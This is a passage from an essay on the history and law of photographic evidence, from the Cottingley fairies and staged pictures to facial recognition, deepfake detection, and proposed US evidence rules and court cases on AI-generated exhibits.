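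Harold Snelling, a photographic expert, correctly reported that each negative was a single exposure made outdoors and that nobody had retouched it. He also said that the fairies had moved during the exposure and that he saw no sign of card or paper models, but a negative could not support those conclusions. Kodak's technicians also found no sign of faking, but said that this didn't show the pictures were of fairies, and the company refused to certify them. Another firm, Ilford, reported some evidence of faking. Gardner and the writer Arthur Conan Doyle counted these reports as two opinions in favour and one against.

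Kodak's opinion shouldn't have counted as evidence that the fairies were real. Its technicians had assessed what happened to the negative after the shutter closed. Conan Doyle wanted to know what had been in front of the lens, and they had declined to commit themselves on that.

In 1920 Gardner gave the cousins cameras and secretly marked plates, and they produced three more pictures. The marks showed that nobody had swapped the plates, but they couldn't reveal the fakery, because the cousins had done it before they pressed the shutter. Warburton's *The photographs worth far more than a thousand words* describes how they pinned up cut-out figures. Conan Doyle published the first two pictures in *The Strand Magazine* that December. The cousins admitted the trick in 1983, though Frances still maintained that the fifth picture was real.

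A signed provenance record has the same weakness as Gardner's marked plates, because someone can still point the camera at a piece of card.

### Retouching, staging and digital editing

Lawyers staged pictures too. Buccafusco quotes a complaint from Mnookin's history about a photograph that re-enacted a killing as the prosecution's leading witness described it, though at least two other eyewitnesses had told a different story. The complaint was that the picture would fix one disputed version in the jurors' memories. Under the vouching rule, the witness could honestly swear that it matched his account.

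In 1925 a New York tabloid, the *Evening Graphic*, wanted a picture of a woman partly undressing before the jury in a marriage annulment case, but photographers had not been allowed to record it. The paper's staff posed the scene with a model and pasted in the faces of people involved in the trial. The paper called these pictures "composographs" and kept printing them for years.

Computers made altering photographs faster and the changes harder to detect. In 1982, *National Geographic* moved two pyramids closer together in a photograph to fit its cover. By the 1990s, some legal scholars were arguing that courts should exclude all digital photographs unless there was incontrovertible proof that they were accurate, and theorists were announcing the death of photography.

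Buccafusco points out that critics of digital images made the same objections earlier critics had made to film, that the new pictures were too persuasive and too easy to manipulate. They also treated film as the trustworthy standard. He adds that digital images may have needed rules more urgently, because few people could afford to make photographs in photography's early years, whereas digital tools soon became cheap.

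Courts mostly kept their old rules for digital photographs. In Britain, a House of Lords committee recommended in 1998 that the government set no special requirements for authenticating digital images. It preferred better-informed judges and secure records of who had handled each file. In 2010, Carter found no significant case in the three countries he studied that had challenged the admissibility of digital photographs as such. American courts did require an expert who understood the software before admitting a digitally enhanced picture.

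This is only partly reassuring. Law reports don't reveal fakes that nobody challenged, just as the lists of wrongful arrests omit those nobody has discovered. We can tell from the reports that judges felt able to manage, but not how many false pictures courts accepted as genuine.

### What kept photographs believable

People went on trusting photographs through all of this, and philosophers disagree about why. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Regina Rini argues that recordings act as a check on what people say. Sometimes a recording directly corrects a false account. More often, knowing that a recording might exist gives people a reason to describe events carefully and honestly. She thinks the worst danger of convincing fakes is losing that pressure, which would make ordinary testimony less reliable even where nobody has faked anything.

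Joshua Habgood-Coote, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), doubts that recordings were ever independent of social life. He argues that people can learn from recordings because those who make and share them follow norms about how to do it. He also argues that deepfakes aren't unprecedented, since photographs have long been manipulated, and that proposed remedies rely too much on technology.

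The case of the photographer Brian Walski fits his view. In 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* published Walski's picture of a British soldier and Iraqi civilians. He had combined two frames, and someone at another newspaper noticed that some people in the background appeared twice. The paper fired him. His colleagues could have made similar composites, but the risk of losing their jobs gave them a strong reason not to.

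Cheng offers a third explanation, that trust in any kind of evidence depends on how often it is forged. People accept banknotes without much thought because counterfeits are rare. Printed letterhead was harder to forge than handwriting until cheap colour printers made it easier. People strongly trusted photographs when good fakes took skill and time, and Cheng expects jurors to trust them less as faking gets easier. If images become worthless on their own, courts can go back to relying on the witness who presents them, as Wigmore wanted.

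The table shows how these explanations are connected. It gives the chance that a picture is fake after a witness has sworn to it, both for honest witnesses who would rarely swear to a fake and for others who would do so readily. The calculation assumes that witnesses will swear to every genuine picture.

| Share of pictures that are fake | Chance a sworn picture is fake, if witnesses swear to 1 fake in 10 | Chance a sworn picture is fake, if witnesses swear to 9 fakes in 10 |
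|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 9% | 47% |

In the top row the witness's honesty hardly matters, and the picture can expose a lying witness, which is the check Rini describes. In the bottom row the picture is only as reliable as the person behind it, so it can't serve as a check on that person. Habgood-Coote's norms account for the difference between the two right-hand columns. They matter more as fakes become more common, but they don't restore what the top row provided. When half the pictures are false, a picture from a careful witness still has a 9% chance of being fake.

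The history can't settle the philosophers' disagreement, because both conditions held for most of it. Good fakes were fairly rare, and professionals who made them risked their jobs. Image generators change the first condition far more than the second. The disagreement therefore depends on how many pictures come from people who can be sanctioned for faking them. A staff photographer can be fired, but a stranger who sends a newsroom a picture of a flooded ward from a new account risks little.

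Cheng's confidence that jurors will adjust is also open to doubt. He admits that jurors unfamiliar with deepfakes may make mistakes at first, and compares this with their trust in eyewitnesses, which psychologists have shown to be too high. He says courts generally manage that problem with cross-examination and expert evidence, though he notes that New Jersey's supreme court began in 2011 to require special jury instructions, and a hearing before the judge, on eyewitness reliability. The comparison isn't reassuring, because many of the arrests described earlier rested on a witness who picked a lookalike.

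Zhou and colleagues' experiment showed that people can also adjust poorly to announced error rates. If jurors do the same with pictures, some will go on trusting fakes and others will reject everything. Cheng's deeper worry is that in a polarised society jurors will start from very different base rates, depending on whether they distrust the police, scientists or the group a witness belongs to, and no rule of evidence can fix that.

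### How far the parallel with image recognition goes

People now give image recognition tools some of the trust they once gave photographs as the work of the sun. Jackson trusted a photograph because no human hand had drawn it, and a detective who writes "100% match" appears to be making the same mistake about software. In both cases people had already made the important choices, since a photographer picked the angle and a developer picked the training pictures and the threshold.

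Some rules again require a person to vouch for what an image shows, by having an officer confirm a face match or a monitor verify a gun alert. These rules are weaker than the one Wigmore defended, because his witness knew the scene from somewhere other than the picture, as the owner of the horse knew where the stump had stood. The Omnilert employee who verified the alert at Kenwood High School had only the image that the software had flagged. The nearest modern equivalent to Wigmore's rule is to check with a source other than the image, for example by calling the hospital.

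Public learning has been slow and uneven in both cases. Jackson praised the sun's impartiality 13 years after Mumler's hearing was national news, and Buguet's customers never learned. People now have one advantage, since they can practise on labelled examples, but some of the training described earlier made them suspicious of genuine faces.

Photographs are an imperfect precedent for image recognition because jurors can inspect a photograph of a wound and decide for themselves what made it. A classifier outputs a conclusion, such as "gun" or "AI-generated", usually without a reason that anyone can examine, so its output is more like the opinion of an expert who won't explain it. X-rays are a closer precedent than ordinary photographs, because jurors needed a specialist to interpret them, and the other side could hire its own.

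| Evidence | Why someone accepts it | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph with a witness | A person who knows the scene swears that the picture is fair | Whether the witness is honest, and what lies outside the frame |
| X-ray plate | The operator explains how it was made | What the plate shows, on which experts may disagree |
| Security footage | Evidence that the system records reliably | Who the person is, and what led up to the event |
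| Verdict from an image tool | Measured error rates on pictures like this one | Whether this picture resembles the test pictures, and how common the target is |

A picture desk can count a detector's errors with a local test like the one described earlier. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have worked out how often photographs misled juries, because there was no collection of disputed pictures with known answers. Calling a camera's process reliable mainly means that the equipment was working, but the same claim about a detector means little without a false positive rate, a hit rate and a description of the pictures used to measure them.

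Those figures go out of date. The Pennsylvania court could rely on a generation's experience of photography because the basic process hadn't changed, but RINE's hit rate on AI pictures from X roughly halved in under three years as new generators appeared. A supplier can also change a tool overnight, as Google did with its SynthID reader. The same picture may get a different answer next month, so anyone who keeps a verdict as evidence needs to keep the software version, threshold and date with it.

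## How courts now treat image recognition and suspected fakes

Suppose the hospital in the flood photograph sues its insurer and submits the picture of the ward as evidence. If the insurer's lawyer offers the detector's "AI-generated" label as proof that the flood never happened, the judge would have to decide whether the jury may hear a machine's conclusion about an image. The judge would face a different question if the insurer had no detector and simply claimed that the photograph was a fake: whether it is authentic, meaning that it is what the hospital says it is.

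*Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) separates the two problems in a similar way. US federal courts apply different rules to them. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to those rules, has worked on both for three years without adopting a new rule for either.

### When a machine gives the opinion

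Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever calls an expert witness must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets four requirements. It must help the jury, it must be based on sufficient facts or data, it must come from reliable principles and methods, and the expert must have applied them reliably to the case.

The committee's chairman, Judge Jesse Furman, describes a gap in this rule in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). He writes that Rule 702 applies when an expert uses AI to reach an opinion, but doesn't clearly apply when the witness merely "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and has no idea how it works. Nobody can cross-examine the software, and the witness can't explain its result.

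Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying the four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

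Most commenters thought the phrase "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that it literally covers a computer printout. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her wording suits image tools because it would leave out a security video but include a program's claim about who appears in it.

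Others saw no need for a rule. The American Bar Association called it redundant because the rules on experts already cover computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). One witness in a U.S. Courts hearing packet (2026) had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer a generative AI conclusion without an expert. But face recognition and gun detection aren't generative AI, so that search would have missed them. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

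Some critics feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to replace experts with software. Roth replied that the existing rules already allow this. The committee's revised draft of May 2026 partly meets the objection by ordinarily requiring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft also requires advance notice to the other side and replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence".

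### What a judge would ask about an image tool

A note to the draft lists questions for the judge, including whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether its output can be reproduced, and whether someone has validated it in circumstances similar enough to those of the case.

The last question would be hard to answer for many image tools. For example, the National Physical Laboratory's figures for British police software come from sharp photographs, so they would be weak support for a match made from a blurred still. The same question would apply to the insurer's detector when pictures have passed through a messaging app.

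Under the note, a judge should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain, but an expert may overcome this by showing how developers trained it and that validation studies found a low error rate. This is reasonable for a detector that gives no reasons. But the note doesn't mention base rates, which matter just as much. Jurors told only that the detector wrongly flags 3% of genuine pictures could easily conclude that a flagged photograph is 97% likely to be fake.

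The note also suggests telling jurors that machine evidence can be wrong. The experiments described earlier give little reason to expect a general warning like this to help much. An expert who explained what share of such flags are correct would probably help more.

Rule 707 is a long way from taking effect. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to seek comment on the revised draft yet, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. At an October meeting in Boston, invited experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

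### Face searches that the jury never hears about

Rule 707 would do little to prevent wrongful arrests like those described earlier, even if the committee adopted it. The federal evidence rules don't apply to applications for arrest warrants, and at trial prosecutors can leave out the face match and call the witness who picked the suspect from a line-up. In *People v. Reyes* (2020), a New York trial judge wrote that face recognition can help police find suspects but doesn't produce results admissible at a trial. Keeping the match from the jury protects a defendant from an unreliable score such as "93%", but it can hide how the police came to suspect him.

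Defendants have therefore asked for the details of the search. Willie Allen Lynch, convicted in Florida of selling cocaine, wanted the other photographs that the software had returned. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), an appeals court ruled against him because he couldn't show that the people in those photographs looked like him, though he needed the photographs to show this.

In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose information about the facial recognition software used in a robbery investigation, its error rates, the databases, any editing of the picture and the other candidates. A state intelligence centre had searched for the robber's face and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to New York's police, whose search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and two witnesses picked him from photographs.

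The New Jersey approach is better suited to how these mistakes happen. A defence lawyer who knows about the first, failed search can argue that the second found a lookalike, and that the witnesses were then likely to choose him because of the resemblance. The ruling binds only New Jersey's lower courts, and it helps only defendants who know that police ran a search.

### The low bar for a disputed picture

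Authenticity is much easier to establish than an expert's reliability. Under Rule 901(a), the hospital needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the photograph is what the hospital says it is. A nurse's testimony that the ward looked like that is usually enough. Under the silent witness rule, security footage can be authenticated by showing that the system records reliably. The judge doesn't have to believe the nurse, because the jury makes the final decision and the insurer can argue that she is wrong.

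This arrangement assumes that jurors can tell genuine pictures from fake ones once they have heard both sides, and that someone will notice a fake and challenge it.

### The Mendones videos

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in California, plaintiffs without a lawyer asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to decide the case in their favour without a trial. They supported the request with videos of witnesses, photographs and screenshots of messages. The judge herself noticed the suspected fakes among them.

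Two of the videos, exhibits 6A and 6C, appeared to show a woman named Geri Haas giving testimony. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that Kolakowski wrote that the speakers in the suspect videos were monotone, didn't pause where a person would be expected to and seemed "generally robotic". Their mouths didn't match their words. EDRM, a legal technology organisation, quotes her comparison of 6A and 6C with exhibit 36, which seemed to show the real Haas. Exhibits 6A and 6C lacked facial expressions, and the video looped. In another exhibit the person was in colour against a black and white background, and the lettering in some message screenshots was the wrong size and badly spaced.

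Other clues came from outside the pictures. At a hearing in June 2025, Maridol Mendones, one of the plaintiffs, said that some of the witnesses were dead or that she couldn't contact them. In July, the judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain the exhibits, and Mendones tried to blame Haas for one video. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes the judge's answer. According to the file's metadata, an iPhone 6 Plus running a 2021 version of Apple's software had recorded the video, but Apple's AI features need a much newer phone. If the metadata was accurate, those features couldn't explain the video, and if it was false, the file was even less trustworthy.

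Kolakowski dismissed the lawsuit permanently in September 2025. She thought a fine would be too light and a referral for prosecution too severe, according to PilieroMazza's *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Interference*. In November she refused to reconsider, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

These were crude fakes, so the case is poor evidence that judges can spot good ones. Kolakowski also had "lingering suspicions" about many other exhibits but lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate them, according to Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026). The most useful clues for other courts are the ones that don't depend on a fake looking bad, namely the genuine recording of the same person, the questions about how the witnesses could be reached, and the file data that contradicted the explanation.

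### Proposals to shift the burden

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a law and computer science scholar, proposed a stricter rule for cases where one side alleges that evidence is an AI fake. *The End of Reality?* (2025), from the court leaders' association NAPCO, includes the text of their proposal. The federal evidence rules committee has its own working draft, Rule 901(c). Both would require the challenger to first produce some evidence of fakery, so merely saying "deepfake" wouldn't be enough.

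| Rule | What the challenger must show first | What the party offering the item must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(a), in force | Nothing | A reasonable juror could find the item genuine |
| Grimm and Grossman's proposal | A jury could reasonably find that AI altered or fabricated it | Its value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect on the challenger |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated all or part of it | It is more likely than not authentic |

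Suppose the insurer shows that the flood photograph has a watermark from an AI generator, and the judge thinks the photograph is 40% likely to be genuine. Under the present rule, the jury would still see it if a reasonable juror could believe the nurse. Under draft Rule 901(c), the judge would exclude it. Under Grimm and Grossman's proposal, the judge would also have to consider how much the photograph matters to the case and how unfairly it might harm the insurer.

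According to the draft's note, a witness who knows the scene would no longer ordinarily be enough once the challenger has made the first showing, because that person may honestly mistake a fake for the real thing. The rule Wigmore defended in 1904 worked because such a witness could usually tell whether a photograph showed the scene fairly.

It isn't clear how the draft would apply to edited photographs. If someone used AI to widen the frame of a genuine picture of the ward, generative AI would have fabricated part of the image, and a watermark reader might flag it. A judge would then need to ask whether the edit affected anything in dispute. Otherwise the hospital could face a hearing over an edit that doesn't matter to the case.

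Law professor Rebecca Delfino wanted judges, not jurors, to decide whether evidence is authentic. She told Law360 that the committee dismissed her idea "out of hand" (*Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*).

### Why the rule-makers have waited

The committee has held back mainly because courts have seen few deepfakes. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, only 15 of 931 judges reported dealing with deepfakes as an issue. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has argued since 2020 that courts already have the tools they need, and Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026) reports that she still thinks so.

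Only 1.6% of the judges who answered the survey reported a deepfake dispute, which is good evidence that such disputes are rare. Judges can't report fakes that nobody noticed, though, so the survey is weak evidence that deepfakes themselves are rare. Kolakowski's unexamined exhibits show that a suspected fake can go unresolved even when the judge is alert.

The committee hasn't yet published Rule 901(c) for comment, but Furman writes that it wants a draft ready so that it can act without delay. Baker Botts describes the committee as apparently split, and Delfino expects judges to wait at least three to five years for new tools. In October 2026, specialists from OpenAI and Meta warned the committee that fakes will become harder to identify in court, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

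The opposite danger is that someone falsely claims genuine evidence is fake, and the existing rules have worked against this in some reported cases. The draft note cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence show jurors how easily someone can fake a text message. The defence had offered nothing to connect the demonstration to the messages in the case.

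Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. A rule like that wouldn't have covered the Mendones plaintiffs, who represented themselves.

### Testing people and chatbots on legal evidence

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, June 2026) measured how well people and chatbots spot the kind of fake picture that might turn up in an ordinary dispute. The researchers collected 200 genuine photographs in ten categories, including damaged cars, spoiled food, faulty products and receipts. A chatbot described each photograph, and six image generators each made a fake from the description, for a total of 1,200.

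The researchers recruited 136 adults online, with no forensic training, and showed each of them ten genuine pictures and ten fakes. Participants could answer "unsure", which they did 5.4% of the time. Excluding those answers, participants caught 65.4% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 35.8% of the genuine pictures, a d′ of about 0.8. They did worst on genuine receipts, rejecting 51% of them, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper.

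Four chatbots judged all 1,400 pictures. None of them called a genuine picture fake, and they caught between 32% and 58% of the fakes. On pictures from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the generator whose fakes were hardest to detect, the chatbots caught 5.9% on average and people caught 48.5%. Tan and colleagues describe the human result as no better than chance, because a coin toss would catch half. But the participants called only 36% of genuine pictures fake, so they were slightly more suspicious of these fakes than of genuine pictures.

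The table shows how useful a verdict would be to a judge who thinks an exhibit is equally likely to be genuine or fake. The calculation uses a false positive rate of 1.5% for the chatbots, because their true rate could be that high even though they made no errors on 200 pictures.

| Who judges, and which fakes | Fakes caught | Chance it is fake after a "fake" verdict | Chance it is fake after a "real" verdict |
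|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, all six generators | 65.4% | 65% | 35% |
| Lay people, Gemini-3-Pro-Image only | 48.5% | 58% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, all six generators | 57.8% | 97% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini-3-Pro-Image only | 14.0% | 90% | 47% |
| GPT-5.1, all six generators | 32.2% | 96% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro-Image only | 1.5% | 50% | 50% |

If one of the better chatbots flags an exhibit as a likely fake, that could reasonably help a challenger make the first showing under draft Rule 901(c). If the chatbot finds no sign of fakery, that would do very little to help the other side prove the exhibit is authentic. Judges aren't bound by most of the evidence rules when deciding whether to admit evidence, so a judge could consider a flag that the jury would never hear about. Someone would still need to test the tool's false positive rate on pictures like the exhibit.

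Asking several chatbots doesn't solve the problem. All four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with the roughly 10% expected if their mistakes were independent. People's mistakes overlapped less with the chatbots' mistakes. For example, all four chatbots confidently called a fake image of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes real, but a participant rejected it because nobody would plate burnt food that way.

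Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained people, chatbots and provenance records. Their case is plausible, but the study didn't test a working combination. On 15.2% of the pictures, most people and most chatbots were wrong, and for the rest someone would need to know which group to believe.

The study also makes the chatbots' confidence look less reliable than it would with equal numbers of real and fake pictures. GPT-5.1 was right only 29% of the time when it was most confident, compared with 65% at a lower level of confidence. But six in seven of the pictures it was shown were fake, and it called most pictures real, so its "real" verdicts were bound to be wrong often. People saw equal numbers of real and fake pictures, so their confidence scores aren't directly comparable with the chatbots'.

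The three specialised detectors in the study caught between 0% and 9% of the fakes. They date from 2020 to 2023, so their results can't be used to judge current commercial products. Hive, for example, caught 75% of the false documents in Yang and colleagues' test.

The participants weren't jurors and had no testimony or case file, so a real jury might do better. But the study gives little reason to trust jurors' judgment of a picture alone, and it offers no evidence that judges would do better. Taking more time didn't seem to help either. Accuracy was 72% for the fastest fifth of answers and 61% for the slowest, probably because people spent longest on the hardest pictures. Grossman told Thomson Reuters that too much warning could make jurors cynical about legitimate evidence, while no guidance could leave them "pulling out magnifying glasses".

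### Canada and England

Canadian courts have faced defendants who claimed that genuine recordings were fakes. In *R. v. Flett*, the accused argued that Snapchat videos of them waving a handgun were deepfakes, and that the court should exclude the videos unless the prosecution proved them real. According to Blakes, the judge found that the accused had merely raised the "spectre of AI", and relied on testimony that the people in the videos looked as the accused did when police arrested them. That testimony links the videos to the accused, but a good fake would match their appearance too. The Canadian Judicial Council has since issued guidance for judges on fakes and false claims of fakery.

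Ontario may go further in civil cases. Its rules committee has sent the attorney general a proposal on evidence that is challenged as AI-made. The party offering the evidence would have to show that the evidence's value as proof exceeds its prejudicial effect, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). This is close to Grimm and Grossman's test. The Toronto Lawyers' Association objected that existing law can already handle such cases.

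Criminal courts in England take the opposite approach to Rule 707 and presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the machine had operated properly. The Post Office then prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, using shortfalls recorded by its Horizon accounting software. Horizon had faults, but the defendants had little chance of proving this because the Post Office and its supplier held the technical records. Parliament overturned the convictions by statute in 2024.

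The presumption suits image recognition even less than it suits accounting software. A faulty accounting program gives a wrong total, but a detector or face search can be wrong even when it is working as its makers intended. Evidence that it was working properly that day wouldn't show how often it flags genuine photographs as fake or returns lookalikes. A defendant would need its error rates on similar pictures, and the police or the supplier may be the only ones who have them.

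In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. Its proposed scope covered evidence that software generates, but not photographs and video that a device merely records. The review would therefore cover a face match, but not the security camera still that police used for the search.
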